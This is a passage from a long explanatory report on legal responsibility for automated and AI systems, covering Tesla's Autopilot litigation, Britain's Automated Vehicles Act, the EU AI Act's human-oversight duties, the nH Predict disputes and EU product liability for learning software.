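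Under Florida law, juries must judge a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, so that they don't hold a 2019 car to later standards. This makes sense for a part that the manufacturer can't easily change after the sale, but less sense when the company can collect records of misuse and change the rules in every car with a software update. Tesla could have used existing technology to close the loophole that let McGee restart Autopilot by shifting into Park. It is harder to say whether Tesla should have recognized the pattern of misuse and acted on it within the three months he owned the car.

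An update may not be enough, either. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads after the recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for car safety, opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. That number alone isn't enough to tell whether the update helped, because it doesn't account for how far those cars had driven or how many crashes they would have had without the update.

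The car's data was also central to proving fault. The times of the alerts, the record of McGee's strikeouts and the video showing what the computer had detected all came from the car or from Tesla. Without them, the jury would have had little evidence beyond McGee's memory, and he told the police it had all happened very fast. The data helped both sides, since it also showed that his hands were on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator.

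Tesla designed the systems that produced this evidence and was in the best position to explain it. When the video showed that the car had detected the Tahoe, the company could answer that shadow mode was not connected to the brakes. That may be true, but the plaintiffs could not easily check it. According to the District Court, Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own.

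The plaintiffs also told the jury that Tesla had mishandled the crash data. Tesla calls this a "false narrative of a deliberate coverup" and notes that Bloom found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. It wants a new trial partly because it argues that the jury should never have heard this evidence. An independent copy of the data, made soon after the crash, would have prevented much of this dispute.

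### Britain's plan to make the company responsible

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance who is responsible for the driving, rather than leaving a jury to divide the blame after a crash. Before a car can legally count as self-driving, the government must authorize it, and a company must agree to answer for how it drives. The car must be able to drive legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without anyone watching it.

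The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, this person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. The company also has to keep the car up to standard after authorization, so it would be responsible for an update that made the driving worse.

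Under a 2018 law, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim would not have to begin by suing the manufacturer. Benavides's family, by contrast, had to wait more than six years for a verdict and are still waiting for the appeal.

Autopilot as it worked in 2019 could not have qualified under the Act, because the driver had to watch the road. McGee would have been responsible for his driving in Britain too. But the Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself without supervision. That rule addresses the plaintiffs' complaint about Tesla's advertising, though a court would have to decide whether the name "Autopilot" alone breaks it.

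Responsibility can return to the user during a journey if the car reaches a situation it can't handle. The car may ask him to take over, and he loses his protection once the time allowed for this has passed. The Act requires that he have long enough to prepare to drive safely, and that the car can deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. An alert 1.65 seconds before a crash would be too late. Even a longer period could be unfair to someone who has legitimately been watching a film and must look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do. If regulators set the time too short, they would create a moral crumple zone by law.

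The Act also provides for inspectors who will investigate automated vehicle incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame. They will have powers to obtain evidence, so an investigation need not depend on what a company chooses to hand over.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system depended on regulations that the government still had to write. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026. Until the rules on authorization are in force, a private driver in Britain remains responsible for watching the road, whatever the car can do.

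## The European duty to supervise high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act requires someone to supervise AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, whereas Britain plans to free the person in the driver's seat from supervising a car while it drives itself. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and many that form part of products such as medical devices. The bank's fraud filter would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting fraud.

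The duty would apply to a hiring tool. In another hypothetical example, a software company sells an employer a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. Every month, the company retrains the program on records of whom its customers interviewed and hired. A recruiter reads the applications, sees the scores and decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

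### What the provider and the employer must do

The provider must build the tool so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, requires that the recruiter be able to understand the tool's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. She must also be able to interpret its scores correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the tool safely. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, two competent people must usually also confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

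The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an employer using an AI hiring tool must choose a recruiter who meets these requirements. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool to help make decisions about them. If the employer substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it on its own staff records, it may also take on the provider's duties.

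*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must enable the recruiter to be aware of the bias, but the employer decides how many applications she handles and what happens to her if she rejects too many of the system's scores.

The tool must log events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to help people identify new risks and substantial modifications. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out, and the employer must do the same with the logs it controls. Six months may be too short for an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination after a year of rejections.

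The logs may contain little about the recruiter. For biometric identification, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to identify the people who checked a match, but it has no such requirement for hiring. An employer could keep every score without recording how long the recruiter spent on an application or whether she changed her mind after seeing the score.

High-risk systems that keep learning in use should also limit feedback loops that reinforce bias, as appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* explains. This duty comes from Article 15(4). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* calls it Article 15's "most under-documented obligation" and gives the example of a screening tool that learns the outcomes only of candidates it advanced.

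The hiring tool has the same problem as the bank's filter. The employer could break the feedback loop by interviewing a small random sample of low scorers and sending the results to the provider. Article 15(4) fits a tool that learns during use better than one its provider retrains monthly, but monthly retraining creates the same loop.

### When the scores shift

Suppose that after the March update, the tool gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, and the share of them invited to interview falls from 20% to 12%. The recruiter is unlikely to notice, because each low score may look reasonable by itself. An 80% chance of detecting the fall would require data on about 136 of these applicants, by the formula used earlier for a device's error rate. An employer that gets 10 a week would need about 14 weeks to collect that much data, but a provider with 50 such customers could do it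 in two days if they all shared their figures.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining. The Act assigns most systemic oversight to the provider. The provider must collect and analyze data on the tool's performance throughout its life, as set out in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, describes this monitoring as key for systems that continue to learn. The employer must inform the provider "where relevant", which leaves some doubt about how much the employer has to share.

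If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers applicants' fundamental rights even when the recruiter follows the instructions, it must suspend the tool. It must also alert the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The employer does not have to prove discrimination first.

The provider then has to investigate and correct the tool. If the lower scores broke EU discrimination law, they would count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption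 of critical infrastructure. These short limits don't help until someone notices the problem, which here could take 14 weeks.

Providers must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The article does not clearly forbid scheduled retraining in the meantime. By June the provider would have replaced the March version three times, so it should keep a copy of every version.

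The March update could also require a new conformity assessment if it was a substantial modification. As with medical devices, that depends on whether the provider planned for such a change in the first assessment. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. If a large provider or employer breaks its duties, regulators can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

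These rules are harder to apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens and ranks applicants as high-risk. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The provider of such an agent could not show whether it had planned for the change in the agent's behavior.

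### A start date in 2027 or later

The duties on oversight, logs and feedback loops do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. They will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

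Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* reports that the duties to monitor systems and report incidents began on August 2, 2026. These duties probably have little effect so far, because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. The Act will apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A provider that starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether monthly retraining on new data would change the design. If not, the tool could score people quite differently by 2030 and still be exempt.

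The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards are meant to turn the Act's broad requirements into steps engineers can follow, and a provider that follows them can generally presume that it complies. Nannini and colleagues reviewed the drafts as they stood in January 2026. Only the quality management draft had completed its public consultation, and the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still a confidential working draft. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

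Until then, companies can use guides such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could leave providers of hiring tools only three months to apply it.

### The case for the duty and Green's objection

Supporters of the duty want someone to be able to step in before an employer rejects an applicant because of a bad score. Technical safeguards can't remove every risk, and some of the remaining decisions are about fairness. For example, a recruiter may see that an applicant's career break was due to illness and think it wrong to hold the break against him.

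Under Article 86 of the Act, a rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that seriously affects him. Logs and incident reports provide a record of errors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the aims of incident reporting. If one employer's report reveals a fault, regulators may be able to act before the tool harms applicants elsewhere.

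Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, doubts that people can provide the protection this argument assumes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people often cannot do the oversight asked of them. They struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is, and their overrides can add errors and bias. He argues that requiring oversight can then make things worse by legitimizing a poor system and shifting blame from those who chose it to the person reviewing its output. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it.

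Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs legal responsibility for the system's errors. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the employer, so it doesn't directly make the recruiter liable. But if an applicant complains, the employer can point to a trained recruiter who could have reversed the score but didn't.

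The experiments described earlier support part of Green's objection, since reviewers often made a strong AI's decisions less accurate. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims there is no evidence that oversight works. This is too strong, because people in the bird experiment who saw the AI's predictions did better than the AI alone.

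Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires much more than having a person present. The provider has to make the tool understandable, and the employer has to give the recruiter training, authority and support. An employer that gave her none of these would be breaking the law, so its failure would be weak evidence against the law itself. The 2026 amendment weakened the general duty to teach staff about AI, so companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

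This is a good reply to Green's point about legitimacy if regulators enforce the requirements. It is less convincing about time. If 5,000 people apply for a set of jobs and the recruiter spends five minutes on each application, she will need more than ten working weeks. If the employer gives her one week, she will have 29 seconds for each. Article 26 leaves the employer free to organize its own resources. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but until a regulator or court confirms this, employers can argue otherwise.

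Training can teach the recruiter about automation bias but not which scores are wrong, and she may have no other information that would reveal the errors.

### Reviewers and targets in the nH Predict disputes

The AI Act does not apply to the disputes over nH Predict in the United States, but they show how an employer can weaken its reviewers' authority. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insure many older Americans.

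STAT reported in November 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth required its case managers that year to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1% of the program's prediction. The earlier limit was 3%. Employees who strayed too far risked discipline or dismissal. Case managers discussed patients' care with nursing homes and families, but only a company physician could refuse coverage.

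UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company does not use it to decide coverage. It says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

A target of 1% leaves very little room for judgment. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, the program predicts a 17-day stay for each, and the target applies to the total of 340 days. She can exceed that total by 3.4 days. If one patient needs another week to walk safely, she has to discharge others early or miss her target. With the old target of 3%, she would have had about 10 days.

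If STAT's account is right, the naviHealth case supports Green's concern, because the company had people review the program's predictions while pressing them to agree. It also supports the defenders' reply, because the case managers often had clinical training but lacked the freedom to use it. A European employer that punished recruiters for departing from a score would have trouble showing that the recruiters had the "authority" Article 26 requires, though the regulator would first have to find out about the punishment.

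In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and families allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to override the judgment of patients' own doctors. They claim that the program has a 90% error rate, because more than nine in ten appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

The appeals alone can't establish such an error rate. Of 10,000 denials, 20 would lead to an appeal and about 18 of those would end in a reversal. Nobody would review the other 9,980. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials. The low number of appeals is also worrying because it means that review after the fact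 corrects very few errors, however many there are.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told patients in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could, without rewriting Medicare's rules, consider whether the company had kept that promise. Tunheim did not decide whether nH Predict had made the decisions or whether any denial was wrong.

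A US Senate subcommittee obtained internal documents from UnitedHealth and other insurers and reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but the figures don't show how much of it nH Predict caused. Finding out would require comparing the program's predictions with the case managers' and physicians' decisions, patient by patient.

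### When a score is already a decision

European courts can look past the person who formally makes a decision. On December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained the method only in general terms, calling the details a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

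The central provision in the case was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but even then the person must usually be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

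The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The EU judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

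The ruling answers part of Green's objection, because a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee act on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the hiring tool if recruiters nearly always follow it. The provider might then have to justify the score as an automated decision, even though the employer signs the rejection letters. In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

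The court did not say how heavily a lender or employer must rely on a score before the ruling applies. Counting how often recruiters follow the score isn't enough to show that they rely on it, because they might read each application carefully and agree with an accurate tool. A court would need evidence of what they would have decided without the score.

### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can reveal that an employer has assigned nobody to oversight, but an employer can pass it without giving the recruiter any real influence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to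 an organizational chart and assume it is sufficient proof of oversight.

Yin and colleagues proposed planted errors as a way to pay reviewers, but employers can also use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An employer could take 100 old applications, give them deliberately wrong scores, such as low scores for people who clearly met every requirement, and mix them into a recruiter's normal work. If she corrects 40 of them, she probably catches between 31% and 50% of errors like these. The employer would also need to include correctly scored applications to count her wrong overrides. If she overrides 9 of 300 correct scores, her true rate of wrong overrides is probably between 1.6% and 5.6%. The employer could put these two rates into the override formula to estimate whether her review makes decisions more accurate.

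In an override audit, an independent reviewer checks a random sample of real decisions, including those where the recruiter followed the score. The override rate alone is hard to interpret. A recruiter who overrides 1% of scores may have an excellent tool, or she may not be reading the applications. But if the rate falls sharply when managers introduce a target and the tool hasn't changed, the target is probably the reason, so auditors should ask for staff targets and disciplinary records. An audit limited to nH Predict's accuracy would have missed the pressure that naviHealth's employees described to STAT.

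An employer could test the score's influence separately from its accuracy by giving several recruiters the same old applications with randomly varied scores. If the recruiters invited 60% of the applicants when the scores were high and 15% of the same applicants when the scores were low, the score would be having a large effect on their decisions, even if they believed they were deciding independently. A court could use such a result to judge whether the employer "draws strongly" on the tool.

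The power to stop the tool needs testing too. *What Article 15 actually asks for* recommends specifying in advance what replaces a failed system, whom to notify and how accurate the replacement should be. It warns that if nobody has tested a fallback, people are only assuming it works. The employer could turn the tool off for a week and measure how quickly and how well the recruiters review applications without scores.

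The Act does not clearly require any of these experiments. A large employer could manage them, since 400 test applications at five minutes each take about 33 hours of a recruiter's time. Repeating the test after every major update would take more time, and a small company may not have enough suitable applications. The provider could run shared tests with recruiters from many customers, which would show whether people can spot the tool's errors under good conditions. Each employer would still have to check whether its own recruiters have the time and freedom to correct those errors.

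## European product liability for systems that keep learning

Even if a provider and a deployer both carry out their AI Act duties, a system could still hurt someone after learning something nobody expected. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in such cases it may not be fair to blame anyone.

Matthias started from the ordinary view that blame requires control and foresight. The manufacturer of a conventional machine fixes its rules in advance, so if it fails, we can blame the manufacturer for a bad design or the operator for using it wrongly. But a learning machine changes its own rules during use. As it learns, its behavior depends less on its programmers and more on what it encounters. Some learning machines work by trial and error, so they are bound to make mistakes while people are using them. Matthias concluded that society must either give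 up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

One reply is that people are still responsible for releasing a learning machine and for failing to monitor it. The owner of an untrained dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows it may bite somebody. Similarly, a company that sells a learning system to 100,000 people can't tell which of them will get a dangerous answer, but it can expect that some will. It can limit what the system learns, measure its errors and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It deserves blame if it neglects these things.

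This reply covers many real cases, but not those in which a company takes every reasonable precaution and still causes harm. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, as may also be true when a patient has a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. The absence of blame is a gap only if every serious harm must be somebody's fault, which seems doubtful.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent the gap through design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, they set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for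 its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An insulin pump that cuts the dose when blood sugar falls may track a doctor's reasons better than one whose doses a tired nurse approves without looking. But continued learning can undermine both conditions. A retrained pump may stop responding to a warning sign, and the engineer who understood last year's version may not understand this year's. Someone would have to check both conditions again after each major change. Even then, the theory describes what people should build, and we still have to ask who was at fault when a company fails to build it.

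Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including judging their character, asking them to justify what they did, and imposing a penalty. Even when nobody deserves anger, people can demand an explanation from a company and make it change its product. His argument is convincing about accountability, since OpenAI could explain its April 2025 update whether or not any employee deserved blame for it. Matthias could rightly reply that a victim may still look for a culprit and not find one, but she can get her medical bills paid anyway.

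### Compensation without blame

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law To Cover Harms* (2026) gives two traditional reasons for this rule. Manufacturers can use insurance or slightly higher prices to spread a loss that may ruin a single victim. Victims also find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a company.

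The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so injured people will sue under those laws. The new rules cover products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products from that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

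The Directive counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software that people use online without downloading it, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the effect on it of any ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer therefore can't dismiss what the product learned as irrelevant, though learning doesn't by itself make a product defective.

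Courts normally judge a product as of the moment it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, they judge it as of the moment that control ended. Under Article 4, control includes updates and modifications that the manufacturer makes or permits, as well as the mere ability to supply updates, directly or through another company. A company that could have sent an update but never did can therefore still be in control.

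### A dosing app two years after sale

In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes buys an insulin dosing app in March 2027. Before each meal, she enters the amount of carbohydrate it contains, and the app recommends a dose. The app starts with one unit of insulin for every 10 grams and adjusts this ratio based on her blood sugar readings.

In February 2029, she takes steroid tablets for three weeks. Steroids raise blood sugar, so the app learns to recommend one unit of insulin for every 5 grams of carbohydrate. She finishes the tablets in March, but the app needs many new readings to change back. For a meal with 60 grams, it recommends 12 units instead of 6. Her blood sugar plunges, she faints on the stairs, and she breaks her hip. Her medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to €60,000.

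She can claim because she is a natural person (a human being, not a company) with a physical injury. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. She has three years to start a case from the day she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The app's terms of use can't take away her right to claim.

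She then has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Her hospital records and a screenshot of the recommended dose would probably make the claim plausible. If so, Article 9 requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the history of her ratio, the results of any tests on steroid users, and similar complaints. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the material in a form she can understand.

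If the company withholds the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. The same presumption applies if the app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. A recommendation of 120 units would be an obvious malfunction, but 12 is less clear because it could be the right dose for somebody else.

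She may not need a presumption to establish the defect. If the records show that the company never tested what happens when a user stops taking steroids, she can argue that people are entitled to expect an app not to double their insulin without checking why. Once the court accepts the defect, it presumes that the defect caused any injury typical of it, and fainting is typical of an insulin overdose. The company can rebut this, for example with sensor readings showing that her blood sugar was normal when she fell.

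Records sometimes don't show why a learning system changed. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or causal link, even after disclosure of evidence, the court must presume what she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut this presumption.

This also gives her some protection if the records are missing. The company has to disclose only evidence it has, so it isn't refusing disclosure if it never recorded her ratio. Poor record-keeping could therefore spare a company some damaging evidence, but it would also make a presumption harder to rebut.

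### The company's defenses

The company's most obvious defense is that the app was safe when the company sold it, because the ratio was right for her in March 2027. Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably arose later, but not when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. The company can update the app, so the defense should fail. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) likewise concludes that manufacturers can be liable for defects that an AI system learns while it remains under their control.

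She could also argue that the defect was there from the start, because the company put no limit on how far the ratio could move.

The company might next argue that it could not have foreseen the error. To use this defense, it must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the app went on sale or while the company controlled it. Doctors have known for decades that steroids raise blood sugar, and a test on a simulated patient would have revealed the problem. It doesn't matter that no engineer could have predicted this woman's ratio on that day.

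If nobody could have discovered the defect, an injured person who did nothing wrong might receive nothing in a country that keeps this defense. The Directive allows states to drop it under certain conditions. According to a mid-2026 commentary on Mondaq, Finland planned to go without it, while Sweden and Germany planned to keep it.

To use compliance with the law as a defense, the company would have to prove that legal requirements caused the defect. A certificate for the app isn't enough, since no rule required the company to let the ratio double.

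Her own mistakes can reduce the award. If the app had warned her to check her doses with a doctor while taking steroids and she ignored the warning, a court might put a quarter of the fault on her and award €45,000. Under Article 13, a nurse's mistake wouldn't reduce what the company owes her. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the jury's division of fault left Tesla owing only a third of the compensatory damages.

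### If a clinic had retrained the app

Suppose instead that the company's app never let the ratio move by more than 20%. After the steroids, it would have recommended at most 7.5 units for the same meal. A clinic then retrained the app on its own patients' records, removed the limit without the company's consent, and supplied the new version to the woman.

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules define what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Removing the limit would probably meet both conditions.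 The woman could then claim from the clinic without proving carelessness. The clinic could avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part its retraining hadn't affected, such as the code that reads her glucose sensor.

The Directive covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so it is unclear how it applies to a public clinic. Free supply can count as commercial, but courts may have to decide whether treating patients in a public health service does too.

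The company would argue that the defect arose after sale and outside its control. That seems fair if it could not have known what the clinic had done. But if it could still send updates to the clinic's copy, the woman could point to the broad definition of control. Her argument would be stronger if the clinic had reported dangerous doses and the company had done nothing.

The result changes if the company agreed to the retraining or supplied a tool for it. The modification is then within the company's control, so the company remains liable, and the clinic doesn't become a manufacturer by making the change. The woman might still sue the clinic for negligence under national law. If both are liable under the Directive, she can recover the full €60,000 from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other.

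### Losses the Directive does not cover

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, property used only for professional purposes, or data used for professional purposes. PocketOS, which lost its business database, would have had no claim. The Directive exempts free and open-source software if nobody developed or supplied it commercially, though Legal 500 notes that a manufacturer who builds such software into a commercial product may be liable.

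Purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under the Directive. The bank customer whose rent payment was blocked by a fraud filter couldn't use it to recover her late fee. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool couldn't use it either, although losing a job offer may cost him far more than a damaged phone.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped such people. It would have applied to claims based on fault, for any kind of loss that national law compensates. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The customer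 and the applicant therefore have to rely on national law, contracts, and rules on discrimination or data protection.

The Directive's time limit is also hard to apply to learning systems. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, but changes that result from learning may not count as one if the manufacturer planned for them in its first risk assessment. If the woman had kept using the app and fainted in 2038, her claim could have expired the year before, even if the company had installed an update the week she fainted.

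### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states must put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. On November 3, Eversheds Sutherland reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other states had started, and 13 had made no significant progress. The count appears to omit Germany's new act, which was published on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

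Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks after the EU directive's deadline. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports no published draft law as of December 4. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so delays could weaken some claims.

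National laws will also differ in places, although the Directive tries to prevent this. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face before a court presumes a defect. German courts will be able to order third parties to disclose evidence, so the woman with the dosing app could get records from a cloud provider she isn't suing. A&O Shearman adds that an expert may examine source code or training data without immediately revealing it to the other side.

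Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the two systems will probably operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The Mondaq commentary suggests that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. Lawyers may argue about which system applies to an app that changes every week.

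### The Law Commission's proposals

The new Directive applies in Northern Ireland, but Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was based on the EU's earlier rules. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing parts of the Act. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page, the consultation closes on January 14, 2027, and a final report should follow late that year. The government doesn't have to accept the Commission's recommendations.

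The Law Commission proposes to count software and AI systems as products, compensate people for lost private data, and clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. A company that makes or authorizes certain changes, or fails to supply updates, would lose the defense that a defect arose after sale. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) calls this broadly consistent with the EU's rules.

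The proposals differ more on proof. When a claimant has an arguable case but exceptional difficulty in proving a defect, the company could either accept the alleged defect and pay reduced damages, starting at 50%, or have to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. The Law Commission doesn't propose a presumption of causation, so the woman would still have to prove that the dose made her faint.

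Suppose that her loss was £60,000, that she can prove causation, and that the company would spend an unrecoverable £10,000 fighting the case. Accepting the defect would cost it £30,000. Fighting would cost, on average, £10,000 plus £60,000 multiplied by its chance of losing, so accepting would be cheaper whenever that chance was above one in three. Some victims would get their money sooner, but a woman whose app really was defective might receive only half of what she lost.

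The Law Commission also suggests seven principles for deciding whether a product is unsafe. Under one, a product fails if the producer could reasonably have removed or greatly reduced a risk without losing the product's benefits. A limit on the app's ratio would be an obvious way to do this. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* objects that a product would count as unsafe if it failed any one principle, which could undermine the existing test of all the circumstances. It also says the principles would probably change little for medicines and medical devices that a regulator has already reviewed.

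Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that UK ministers also promised in October's budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches.

### Should liability follow the power to update?

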